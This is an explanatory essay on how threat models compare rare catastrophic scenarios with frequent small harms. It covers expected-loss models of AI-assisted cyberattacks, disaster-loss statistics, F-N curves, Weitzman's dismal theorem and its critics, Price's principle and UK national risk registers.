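# How catastrophic-risk threat models weigh dramatic scenarios against mundane harms

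## What is a threat model, and what makes a harm dramatic or mundane?

A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Security engineers write threat models for computer networks, emergency planners write close equivalents for floods and epidemics, and AI developers write them for the misuse or failure of their own systems. Nobody has the money or staff to guard against everything, so planners also use threat models to decide how much attention each harm gets, and they have long disagreed about how to do this. Dramatic scenarios are sudden, identifiable events with very large losses and a low or unknown probability, such as the release of an engineered virus. Mundane harms are frequent, local or gradual, and small in each instance, such as a fraudulent email or a flooded street.

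The disagreement about AI is lively partly because people have recorded many small harms and no catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a public database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, from car crashes to biased hiring. Disaster researchers have worked on the same problem for longer and have counted losses from both small harms and catastrophes.

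### A worked example

Suppose a criminal group breaks into a small company through a flaw in its public website, copies the company's files, encrypts the originals and demands money twice over, once for the key and once for keeping the copies private. This is close to one of nine cyberattack scenarios that Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built to estimate how much AI helps attackers. They describe each scenario by its actor (on a five-level scale from hobbyists to the most capable states), its target and its vector, meaning the sequence of events that turns the threat into harm. They then combine four quantities:

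*expected annual loss = number of groups × attempts per group per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year. A group gets in 30% of the time. Once in, it reaches the important files 50% of the time, and when it reaches them, it encrypts them 40% of the time. An attempt therefore has a 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%, chance of success. So 5,000 attempts produce 300 successful attacks, and at $200,000 each the expected loss is $60 million a year.

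Each safeguard affects a particular part of the threat model, so an analyst needs estimates for the separate parts, not just the $60 million total, to compare safeguards. If companies repair website flaws faster and halve the chance of entry, the expected loss falls to $30 million. Offline backups leave the number of attacks at 300 but reduce the damage from each. If that damage drops to $120,000, the expected loss falls to $36 million.

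The real models are more complicated. Murray and colleagues take their steps from a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. They assume an attacker must succeed at every step they include, which they call a first-order approximation because real attackers can succeed partially. Experts give ranges instead of single numbers, and a simulation draws many random combinations from those ranges to produce a spread of possible losses. Nine experts gave estimates for one of the nine scenarios. They disagreed far more about how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about how it would change the probabilities, which can only range from 0 to 1. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results for decisions yet, but publish them so that critics can identify the factor they dispute.

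Likelihood here means the frequency or probability of a harm in a given period. Severity means the size of the loss when the harm occurs, and it needs a unit. Murray and colleagues use US dollars throughout, even for sabotage of critical infrastructure, which could also kill people. Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. Disaster analysts often use a yearly version, the average annual loss. BTAA's *Multi-hazard Average Annual Loss*, a library catalogue record for a UN dataset, cautions that a country may see little or no loss over a short period, because the average also includes much larger, rare losses. A flood with a 1% chance each year of costing $6 billion has the same expected loss as the invented ransomware groups, but the ransomware causes about 300 smaller losses every year, while the flood happens on average once in 100 years.

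Writers differ over whether a threat model needs an attacker. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) uses "risk modelling" for the general activity and keeps "threat modelling" for cases with an adversary who intends harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) makes the same distinction because some AI risks involve no clear threat actor. But many people in AI safety use "threat model" for accidents too. This broader sense is more useful for comparing the risks of software with those of earthquakes.

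### Forecasts and stories

A forecaster gives the probability of an outcome by some date and need not explain how it would happen. A threat modeller has to explain how, and usually makes a conditional claim. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives an example: if an AI model scores above a certain level on a test, then with 90% confidence the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. This claim could still be sound if no AI model ever reached that score and the damage never appeared.

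Threat models can still be tested against evidence. Murray and colleagues say that if analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and yearly harm figures show no effect, a review can start from that mismatch. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to check.

A scenario can describe an actor, a setting and a complete chain of events without estimating how likely any of it is. Touzet and colleagues consider this a practical defect, because decision-makers cannot weigh scenarios against each other without estimates. They consider estimates without scenarios just as incomplete, because nobody can tell which paths to harm the estimator has missed. Assigning a probability to each step also shows how quickly the probability of the whole chain falls. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of completing all ten is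 about 11%. But modelling only one route understates the risk when the attacker has several that would work.

AI threat models often cover only part of the path to a catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer whose threat scenarios describe an essential part of that path but omit many external elements. If tests indicate that the developer's model could uniquely enable that part, the developer runs a further threat-modelling exercise to check whether other barriers remain. A positive test therefore isn't enough to estimate harm. Touzet and colleagues argue more generally that a capability score is an input to a risk model, whose output has to be in units of likelihood and harm.

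Murray and colleagues designed their methodology for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. They do not claim that it works for diffuse risks with cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market. An analyst can count ransomware attempts, but it is much harder to say what an "attempt" would be when wages in an occupation slowly fall. The methodology can handle frequent harms, and phishing by amateurs is one of its nine cyber scenarios. Slow harms without a clear starting event fit it badly, so an analyst may leave them out of a threat model even if they are very large.

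### Four differences that need not go together

"Dramatic" and "mundane" each describe four properties of a harm at once: its probability, size of loss, speed and visibility. A great earthquake is dramatic in all four ways, because it is rare, huge, sudden and impossible to miss, but many harms are dramatic in some ways and mundane in others.

A very large loss can be fairly probable. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) rates both a pandemic and a national power outage as catastrophic, but gives the pandemic a 5–25% likelihood and the outage a low likelihood.

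The size of a harm depends on what counts as a single event and on who bears the loss. UNDRR, the UN's disaster-risk office, put direct disaster losses in 2023 at $69.57 billion in North America, or 0.23% of GDP, and at $4.3 billion in Micronesia, or 46.1% of GDP. AI researchers also disagree about how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. For Chin, several million deaths would qualify, while Grey and Segerie start at roughly 10% of the world's population affected.

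Slow harms can add up to enormous damage. UNDRR lists epidemic disease among possible slow-onset disasters, along with drought and sea-level rise, and Grey and Segerie cite an estimate that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people. British emergency planners, however, treat a pandemic as a discrete emergency. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a pandemic develops more slowly than an earthquake but faster than sea-level rise. Chin divides loss of control over AI into sudden and gradual forms and discusses both as catastrophic risks.

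How visible a harm is depends partly on record-keeping. Lightning is sudden and deadly, but a single strike may kill too few people to be recorded in an international database. PreventionWeb's *Intensive and extensive risk* gives 8,862 lightning deaths in India for 1970–2019 and 1,333 for April to July 2019 alone. Since four months account for so much of the fifty-year total, earlier records probably missed most of the deaths. Large harms can also stay hidden. One of the nine cyber scenarios is espionage by a highly capable state, and if the spying succeeds, the victim doesn't know about the loss.

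### Acute and chronic risk

Governments call risks acute or chronic depending on their timing. The UK government defines an acute risk as a discrete event that requires an emergency response, and a chronic risk as a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, the community, a way of life or national security. Neither definition includes probability or total loss. The distinction follows from what responders can do. A city can rehearse its response to a power cut, but a skills shortage has no single moment when crews could be sent out. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) therefore covers 26 medium- to long-term risks separately from the national register of acute risks.

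The two kinds interact. A written answer that Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* reproduces gives the standard case: climate change, a chronic risk, can make the weather behind floods and wildfires more frequent and more severe. In a threat model it can therefore appear as a higher probability of an acute event, and an analyst who also lists it separately with its full cost will count some losses twice. Influence runs the other way too, since the effects of frequent disasters can, as UNDRR notes, accumulate or become chronic for a community. (Accumulative risk, the idea that many smaller harms can build up into a catastrophe, takes this a step further.)

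### Intensive and extensive risk

Disaster researchers sort risk by severity and frequency. UNDRR's *Intensive disaster risk* (2017) defines intensive risk as the risk of high-severity, mid- to low-frequency disasters, mainly from major hazards such as strong earthquakes and tsunamis. UNDRR's *Extensive disaster risk* (2017) defines extensive risk as the risk of low-severity, high-frequency events, mostly local ones such as recurring floods and landslides. A flash flood that wrecks twenty houses is both acute and extensive, so the two pairs of terms don't mean the same thing.

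The main figures come from the *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015), published by UNISDR, the UN office's earlier name. It draws on national records from 82 countries and three states or territories within countries. The dividing line is 30 deaths or 600 destroyed houses. The intensive column below shows the remainder.

| Share of recorded total | Extensive disasters | Intensive disasters |
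|---|---|---|
| Local loss reports | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| Economic loss | more than 45% | less than 55% |
| Deaths | 14% | 86% |

Fewer than 1% of the reports account for most of the deaths. On these data, someone who cared only about lives would study the rare events. Economic loss is split much more evenly, and UNISDR associates extensive disasters with a far larger share of illness and displacement than of deaths. Deaths from extensive disasters also rose almost fourfold after 1990 in the countries with consistent records. Better reporting explains some of the rise in recorded losses, though UNISDR judged its influence low to moderate.

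The 14% depends on where the line between extensive and intensive disasters is drawn. UNISDR chose the threshold at which the fewest disasters would account for as much of the death and damage as possible, which tends to make losses look concentrated, and it concedes that any numerical threshold is arbitrary. PreventionWeb reports a very different result for floods between 1976 and 2016 in 30 countries with high flood mortality. Extensive floods killed 40 people on average and intensive ones 6,200, yet the extensive floods caused about 70% of the deaths, which means there were about 360 of them for each intensive one. PreventionWeb's threshold must also be different, because UNISDR would class a flood with 40 deaths as intensive. The flood figures also leave out earthquakes and tsunamis, which probably affects the result. Whether rare or common disasters kill more people therefore depends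 on the hazard, the period and the threshold.

PreventionWeb now puts the extensive share of economic loss at 68.5%, well above the 2015 figure. The publications are about a decade apart, and the gap may come from changes in the records as much as in the disasters.

Missing records bias the comparison against small events. In the best-known international database, economic losses from disasters in 2012 came to $157 billion. UNISDR extrapolated from national records of extensive disasters and estimated about $250 billion, some 60% more. Low-income households, small businesses and local governments bear most of the uncounted losses. Because these losses rarely appear in national accounts, finance ministries have little data to cite when they consider paying to prevent them.

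Extensive events also happen often enough for analysts to estimate trends from past losses. For intensive risk, analysts rely on computer-simulated losses because, according to PreventionWeb, most of the possible disasters have not happened yet. The evidence on AI is split in a similar way, with incident records for small harms and scenarios for catastrophes. Analysts who rely only on recorded losses will underrate harms that have not happened yet, but they have fewer chances to discover errors in scenarios.

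PreventionWeb's rule of thumb is that governments should reduce frequent losses and insure against catastrophic ones up to a limit. But the two have to be managed together, because a flood wall built for the 1-in-20-year flood may encourage people to build behind it, and then the 1-in-200-year flood destroys more.

Anyone who pays for flood walls, or decides which AI failures to test for, has to choose how much weight to give a rare catastrophe against weekly losses. How do people set those weights, and how should they? If the catastrophe they planned for hasn't happened by the date they expected, it may have been less likely than they thought, the precautions may have worked, or it may be late. How does its absence change the weights, and how should it? Once there is reason to change a threat model, how should its owners revise it?

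## How can a rare catastrophe and a common harm be put on one scale?

A hypothetical country of 50 million people faces two threats. Harm A kills 1,000 of them every year, one at a time, as household falls might. Scenario B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people in a single event. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 1,000 expected deaths a year for each threat, so an average inhabitant has a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of dying from each.

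Suppose a common harm kills 100,000 people over a century, while a rare catastrophe has about a 1% chance of killing 10 million in that time and otherwise kills nobody. Expected loss ignores this difference by design and counts each as about 100,000 deaths. It is the right measure for someone who wants the fewest deaths on average, and a useful starting point for everyone else, because anyone who uses another measure has to explain why.

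Two risks with equal expected losses can warrant different spending. Suppose spending $1 billion on handrails would halve deaths from A, saving 500 lives a year, while spending the same amount on the best known measure against B would cut its probability by a tenth, saving an expected 100 lives a year. The handrails should then be funded first, because they save more lives for the same money. A cheaper or more effective measure against B could reverse that order.

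### Curves of frequency against number of deaths

Safety engineers often refuse to combine frequency and size into one number. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an engineering textbook, lists three criteria: a limit on the risk to any one person, a limit on the risk of accidents with many deaths, and an economic test that weighs the cost of safety against its benefits. A and B give each inhabitant the same chance of dying, so the limit on large accidents can distinguish them but the limit on individual risk cannot. Engineers usually draw the limit on large accidents on a frequency-number (F-N) curve.

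An F-N curve plots the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, F, on the vertical axis. Both axes rise by factors of ten. A causes 1,000 accidents a year that each kill one person, so its curve is a single high point at the left edge. B's curve is flat at 1 in 10,000 from one death to 10 million, then drops to zero. A chemical plant's curve would normally fall between these extremes and slope down, because small accidents happen more often than large ones.

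Regulators draw limits on the same diagram. *Societal risk criteria*, a guide from the safety consultancy TÜV Rheinland, describes two lines. Risk above the upper line is intolerable, risk below the lower one is broadly acceptable, and the operator has to reduce anything in between as far as is reasonably practicable. The slope of the lines reflects a judgement about how much rarer larger accidents should be. If an accident with ten times the deaths has to be ten times rarer, the limit through A also passes through B. If it has to be a hundred times rarer, the limit at 10 million deaths is 1 in 100 billion a year, and B is 10 million times too frequent. TÜV Rheinland notes that a steep line favours designs that cannot produce a very large accident, even if they produce more small ones.

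F-N curves are useful for seeing what kind of risk a plant poses, but they are a poor way to rank plants, whatever the slope of the limit line. The regulator compares the curve with the line at each point and never adds up the deaths. Suppose accidents with N or more deaths may happen at most 0.01/N times a year. A gas terminal can have only one kind of accident, which kills 1,000 people and happens on average twice in 100,000 years. The limit for that size is once in 100,000 years, so the terminal fails. A refinery that sits exactly on the line for every size up to 1,000 deaths passes, even though it kills about 0.075 people a year on average, nearly four times the terminal's 0.02.

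### Should deaths in a large accident count extra?

Catastrophe aversion means treating a death in a large accident as worse than a death on its own. One way to express it is to weight an accident with N deaths as N raised to some power above 1. With a power of 1.2, each of A's deaths still counts as 1, so A scores 1,000 a year. B's 10 million deaths count as about 251 million, and at a probability of 1 in 10,000 that gives about 25,000, or 25 times A's score. Small changes in the power make an enormous difference:

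| Power applied to N | Weight of B relative to A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 25 |
| 1.5 | about 3,200 |
| 2 | 10 million |

Many people feel this kind of aversion. Charles Sturt University's *Societal fatality risk levels*, a page of course notes, compares a 1 in 1,000 risk of one death with a 1 in 1 million risk of 1,000 deaths. The long-run toll is the same, but people usually find the second less acceptable, because many deaths at once are more newsworthy and cause more concern. This explains the preference without justifying it. A better reason for the aversion is that damage can grow faster than the death toll. A country that loses a fifth of its people may also lose the hospitals, farms and tax revenue that keep the rest alive. But an analyst can add those later deaths to B's estimated loss, and raising N to a power as well would count them twice.

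The argument against the extra weight is that it leads to more deaths. With a power of 1.2, a planner would eliminate B before a harm that kills 24,000 people a year one at a time. Over a century, the planner would accept 2.4 million nearly certain deaths to remove a 1% chance of 10 million. The weighting also depends on what counts as one accident. If the same 10 million deaths came from 10,000 separate disease outbreaks that killed 1,000 people each, B's weight would fall from 25 times A's to 4 times. It seems cleaner to count every death equally, include knock-on damage in the loss, and argue separately about harms from which nobody could recover, such as human extinction.

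### When nobody knows the probability

Officials can count A's deaths. B's probability has to come from models and judgement, and it may be wrong by a lot. If it lies anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, B's expected loss lies between 10 and 100,000 deaths a year, so B could be a hundredth as bad as A or a hundred times worse. (Government risk registers place likelihoods in broad bands, which can hide part of such a range.)

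Minimising expected deaths requires averaging over the range of probabilities, rather than taking the middle value, 1 in 10,000, and treating the two harms as equal. Suppose five values are equally plausible: 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Their average is about 1 in 450, which puts B's expected loss at about 22,000 deaths a year. Nine-tenths of that comes from the highest value, and without it the figure falls to about 2,800.

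So a planner who is unsure how likely B is should give it more weight than one who is certain its probability is 1 in 10,000. The dispute about B is then mostly about whether a probability of 1 in 100 is believable, and more evidence about the middle of the range would do little to settle it.

### Heavy tails and Weitzman's argument

B's size is uncertain too. An event that can kill 10 million people might kill 100 million or a billion. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes the event only five times rarer, the larger versions add 2,000 and then 4,000 expected deaths a year to B's original 1,000. If each increase makes it twenty times rarer, they add only 500 and 250. In the first case B has a heavy tail, meaning that the rarest events account for much of the total loss, and an analyst who counts only the 10-million-death version leaves out most of the expected deaths.

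Economists usually write "fat tail" and define it more technically, as one where the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as they get worse. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compares two possible distributions of global warming over this century. He chose them to give nearly the same chance of at least 4.5°C of warming.

| Warming of at least | Thin tail (exponential) | Heavy tail (Pareto) |
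|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 36.1% | 23.0% |
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

At 20°C the heavy-tailed figure is almost 400 times the other, and no data exist that could show which distribution is right.

The best-known argument about such tails comes from the economist Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Weitzman considers an economist who knows that outcomes follow a bell curve, which has thin tails, but has to estimate its width from a limited number of observations. The economist then has to average over many possible bell curves, including some very wide ones, and the average has a heavy tail. More data make the tail less important but never make it thin, because catastrophes are too rare to supply many observations. Averaging over B's possible probabilities had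 a similar effect, because the highest one dominated the average.

Weitzman then asks how much an extra unit of consumption is worth in each outcome. On the standard assumption he uses, someone whose consumption has fallen by half values an extra dollar four times as much as before, and someone left with 1% of their original consumption values it 10,000 times as much. This value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. With a heavy tail, it rises faster than the probability of such outcomes falls, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it would mean that society should give up nearly all its income to prevent even a little warming.

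Weitzman did not take this result literally. To get a finite answer, he set a floor under consumption, using a parameter that resembles the value economists place on preventing one death but represents the value of civilisation. If a life-ending catastrophe has a probability of 0.5% and the parameter is 1,000 times yearly consumption, society should be willing to pay about 83% of its consumption to avoid the catastrophe. If the parameter is 100 times yearly consumption, roughly the figure found in studies of individual lives, the same formula gives 33%. Nobody knows which value is closer to the truth. Weitzman's practical point is that the answer to a heavy-tailed problem can depend on a number that analysts have no good way to estimate.

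For climate change, he estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, over roughly two centuries. He called these estimates "wildly uncertain", but he objected to treating a small, imprecise probability as zero. He argued that, other things being equal, a cautious person should take an extreme event more seriously when its probability is vaguer.

This applies to some frightening possibilities more than others. Weitzman thought that astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to estimate the risk from large asteroids well, and that natural selection gives some reason to doubt that genes from modified crops would overrun wild species. He admitted that his judgement of the crops rested partly on intuition. A risk is heavy-tailed in his sense when we don't know how bad it could get and the loss has no firm upper limit.

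### How far the argument survives its critics

Pindyck accepts that the tails may be heavy but disputes the infinite value of consumption. Zero consumption usually means death, and people place a very large but finite value on avoiding death. Capping the value of consumption removes the dismal result. In Pindyck's simple model, 10°C of warming destroys about 91% of consumption. If the value of an extra unit stops rising at any level of warming below about 10°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives a slightly stronger case for cutting emissions than the heavy-tailed one. This can happen because the thin-tailed distribution makes moderate warming more likely, as the first row of the table shows. With a cap at 15°C, the heavy-tailed distribution gives the stronger case.

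Weitzman had already conceded that a cap makes the result finite. He objected that the answer then depends on where the analyst puts the cap, and Pindyck's own calculation supports this. Measuring the loss in deaths removes part of the difficulty, because B cannot kill more people than are alive. Expected deaths are therefore finite, but if the analyst also counts future generations, it is again unclear how large the loss can be.

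Pindyck's other objection is that planners cannot work out what to pay to avert B by looking at B alone. Suppose society would pay 10% of its GDP to avoid a climate catastrophe if that were the only one it faced. It also faces nuclear terrorism, engineered viruses and other threats, and paying 10% for each of twelve threats would take 120% of GDP. What planners would pay to avert each threat normally falls as the list gets longer. Pindyck still thinks a serious catastrophe that people can do something about justifies action, even without a heavy tail.

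William Nordhaus, who developed the DICE model of climate economics, proposed a test of whether tail events should affect policy. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) applies it to a building code that keeps houses 100 metres from an earthquake fault, based on earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year. The planner repeats the analysis for earthquakes with a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%, and so on. If the safe distance stays near 100 metres, the tail hardly matters. If it grows and then settles, the planner has to include the tail. If it keeps growing, from 200 to 400 to 1,000 metres and beyond, no best policy exists, which is the situation the dismal theorem describes. Nordhaus adds that the tail can account for most of the expected loss and still make no difference to policy. For instance, if nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their probability wouldn't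 affect what a government should do.

Nordhaus also examined ten-year falls in output across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 to see how heavy economic tails are. Large falls were surprisingly common, with output dropping by more than half in 1.1% of cases. But the largest falls became rare quickly enough that the dismal theorem would hold only if people's coefficient of risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe and at least double the value of 2 that Weitzman used.

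This evidence is weaker than it looks. For falls of more than 70%, which come closest to a catastrophe, Nordhaus's estimates lower the required coefficient to about 3.4. That is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck gives as usual in economics, although the estimate has a wide margin of error and depends heavily on Liberia. A country in collapse can also trade with its neighbours and receive aid, but no outside help would be available after a global collapse.

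Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, ran three climate-economy models 100,000 times each and examined the largest estimates of the damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. The tail of the estimates was thin in DICE and PAGE. In FUND, it was so heavy at low discount rates (which give more weight to the far future) that the average damage did not exist. They also analysed 2,786 published estimates and could not reject the dismal theorem. PAGE's tail is thin partly because its builders used input distributions with fixed upper limits, so its results are little evidence about whether the real limits are higher.

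Weitzman (2011) told his critics that he cared far more about the simple ideas behind his approach than about any particular way of stating them. Those ideas hold up better than his infinite result. An analyst who leaves out the worst versions of B should at least check, as Nordhaus suggests, whether including them would change the decision.

### Price's principle

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

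Price gives no formula, but expected loss can serve as one. Suppose a government ignores anything with fewer than 10 expected deaths a year. It can then ignore an accident that would kill 1,000 people if the yearly probability is below 1 in 100. The threshold falls to 1 in a million for an event that would kill 10 million, and to 1 in 800 million for one that would kill all 8 billion people alive. The government can't ignore B, because its probability of 1 in 10,000 is 100 times the threshold for an event that would kill 10 million.

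The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Price argues that AI that could kill everyone should have to meet a much stricter standard. As a very crude upper limit on the risk, he uses the rate for commercial aviation, which is about one serious accident per 10 million flights.

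The comparison needs care because the aviation figure is a risk per flight. Airlines fly about 100,000 times a day, so they still have a few serious accidents a year. Price does not say whether the limit for AI would apply to each new model, each year or the whole technology. The limit is also not especially strict in terms of expected deaths. A yearly 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths a year, almost as many as A.

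Price also concludes that if missing a catastrophe is the worse error, anyone who wants to dismiss B has to show that it is extremely unlikely, a much heavier burden of proof than the one on someone who wants it investigated. In the same way, emergency rooms accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is much worse, and criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse.

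Both examples also depend on the cost of a false alarm. A hospital can afford to test many healthy people because a test is cheap compared with a life, but it couldn't afford to operate on all of them. Price's principle is therefore a strong reason to study B and take inexpensive precautions, but it gives little guidance on whether a country should spend a tenth of its income on preventing B.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

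The principle seems to lead to absurd results when the claimed loss is large enough. If someone describes a threat to all 8 billion people, a yearly probability of 1 in 8 million is enough to match A. If a sceptic puts the probability at 1 in 8 billion, the expected loss drops to one death a year. The first person can then reply that the threat would also prevent 8 trillion people from being born, which brings the expected loss back to 1,000. Nobody could use past events to distinguish 1 in 8 million from 1 in 8 billion, so whoever names the largest loss wins the argument. Writers on existential risk call this Pascal's mugging, after an imagined mugger who has no weapon but describes stakes so vast that even a minute chance of them seems to justify handing over the wallet.

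Nordhaus makes the same objection to Weitzman's assumptions about consumption. They imply that if an asteroid might destroy everything and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, the world should pay however small the probability, even at 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. In practice, he writes, societies tolerate a tiny chance of ruin when removing it would be extremely expensive.

Price accepts that the objection is reasonable and thinks any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. But he considers it irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities researchers have proposed are far from tiny. Researchers could still have made those probabilities up. Price replies that AI differs from other risks in this respect only by degree. *Challenger*'s engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and people who cannot avoid a decision have to use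 rough probabilities from experts, since doing nothing is also a choice. This is persuasive up to a point, but the engineers had designed the part that failed. Price acknowledges that AI experts have no such direct link to a system nobody has built yet, and that leading figures disagree about the danger.

With a cap on the possible loss, like Pindyck's, the stakes can't keep rising forever. Another answer is that precautions carry small chances of disaster too. Weitzman himself asks how to compare the heavy tail of climate change with the tails of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. The mugger's victim can just as easily imagine that paying will cause the disaster. Without evidence for either possibility, the two tiny probabilities are no reason to act one way or the other.

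If analysts ignored every probability below a cutoff, as some people would prefer, whether a threat counted would depend on how finely they divided up the threats. A country may face 1,000 separate threats, each with a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing 10 million people. A cutoff of, say, 1 in 100,000 would remove all of them, although together they have about a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing at least one such disaster, ten times B's probability.

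It is better to ask what a probability estimate is based on. If an analyst derives a probability of 1 in 10,000 from named steps, the estimate may be wrong, but critics can dispute each step and push it down. They can't do this with a probability of 1 in 10 trillion that somebody chose only because it seemed safely small. No clear line separates the two kinds of estimate, and some claims about AI fall in between.

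### Why speculative risks rise to the top

Even careful estimates tend to make people worry more about speculative risks, which affects which risks come first. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, a post on an online forum about effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), starts with someone who hears about a possible threat to human survival and gives it roughly a 10% chance of being a major danger. In the comments, the author explains that only a few threats deserve such a high initial figure, and that the figure for honeybee collapse would be under 1%.

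At that starting point, there is about a 90% chance that a much clearer understanding would reduce the worry. Researchers can reach that understanding for only some threats. Over time, most of those threats drop down the list, while the rest stay near 10%. A threat can therefore reach the top without any new evidence that it is dangerous. Suppose six threats start at 10% and researchers settle five. If the five are independent, there is a 59% chance that all of them turn out to be minor, leaving the sixth at the top only because nobody could investigate it.

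The post cites *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, as an example of this pattern. The book ranks engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks above nuclear war and climate change. Climate researchers can draw on tested models, records of past temperatures and well-defined concepts such as sea level. People who study misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with its makers' goals, rely much more on analogies and on ambiguous terms such as "intelligence". The post's example of evidence from existing AI, systems that play video games, is out of date, but more capable systems do not by themselves make those terms clearer.

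The author argues that people's worry about AI is rational, using an example of two slot machines. Each has a 10% chance of being a machine that always pays, and otherwise never pays. The player cannot see the winnings. One machine has a model number, so the player can call the manufacturer and will probably learn that it never pays. The other has no markings, so its chance of paying stays at 10%. The player should keep pulling the lever on the unmarked machine, even though it probably never pays. Similarly, people may be right to concentrate on a speculative risk, even if later observers who know more will probably think they overrated it.

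One commenter objected to the 10%. For most alarming ideas people hear about, the commenter expected to end up at 1% or lower about 99 times in 100. Even if the remaining case were certain doom, the right starting estimate would be only about 2%, because today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates one expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. The author's 10% also follows this rule if further study has a 90% chance of lowering the estimate to nearly zero and a 10% chance of raising it to nearly 100%. The two disagree about how many alarming ideas survive scrutiny. This disagreement matters a great deal for a risk that nobody can study well, because little evidence will arrive to correct a bad starting estimate.

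The same reasoning applies to B, whose average probability across the five equally plausible values is about 1 in 450. If researchers discovered the true value, the estimate would have an 80% chance of falling and a 20% chance of rising to 1 in 100. A planner who expects it to fall still has no reason to lower it in advance, because the less likely increase would be much larger. Years without B are also evidence for a lower probability, but this evidence builds up slowly when the yearly chance is so small. The planner has good reason to pay for research that could rule out 1 in 100, because that value accounts for about 20,000 of B's 22,000 expected deaths. For some speculative risks, however, nobody yet knows what such research would look like.

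## How do government risk registers weigh them?

The UK government scores the likelihood and impact of each emergency it wants the country to be ready for. Its *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, including floods, terrorist attacks and nuclear miscalculation abroad.

This list could include Scenario B, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people. Harm A has the same expected deaths, but it could not be listed because its victims die one at a time and there is never an emergency to respond to.

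### How the pandemic got its scores

According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials draw up the list of risks by consulting experts in government, universities and industry. A department or other public body owns each risk and estimates its likelihood and impact.

The owner first describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The pandemic scenario in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) is a respiratory disease that makes half the population ill, about 33.5 million people. Of these, 4% (1.34 million) need hospital treatment and 2.5% (about 840,000) die, and the emergency lasts at least nine months. The 2026 edition also assumes that up to half the population has symptoms.

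Next, the owner estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For malicious risks such as attacks, the period is two years because these threats change faster. Analysts assess these risks by weighing the attackers' intent against their capability and the weaknesses of their targets. The 2026 register gives the pandemic a 5–25% likelihood, which is a yearly chance of between 1% and 5.6% if the risk is the same every year.

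Officials score a risk's impact by rating seven kinds of harm from 0 to 5 and combining the ratings into one number. The seven cover human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international relations. The table shows the likelihood scale beside two of the impact scales, with the impact thresholds from the 2025 edition.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
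|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

The pandemic easily passes the highest thresholds. The UK Health Security Agency adapted the same scenario for its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) and put the economic cost at £1.9 trillion. After outside experts have challenged the figures, officials plot the risk on a matrix of likelihood against impact, with lines showing how uncertain each score is. The pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

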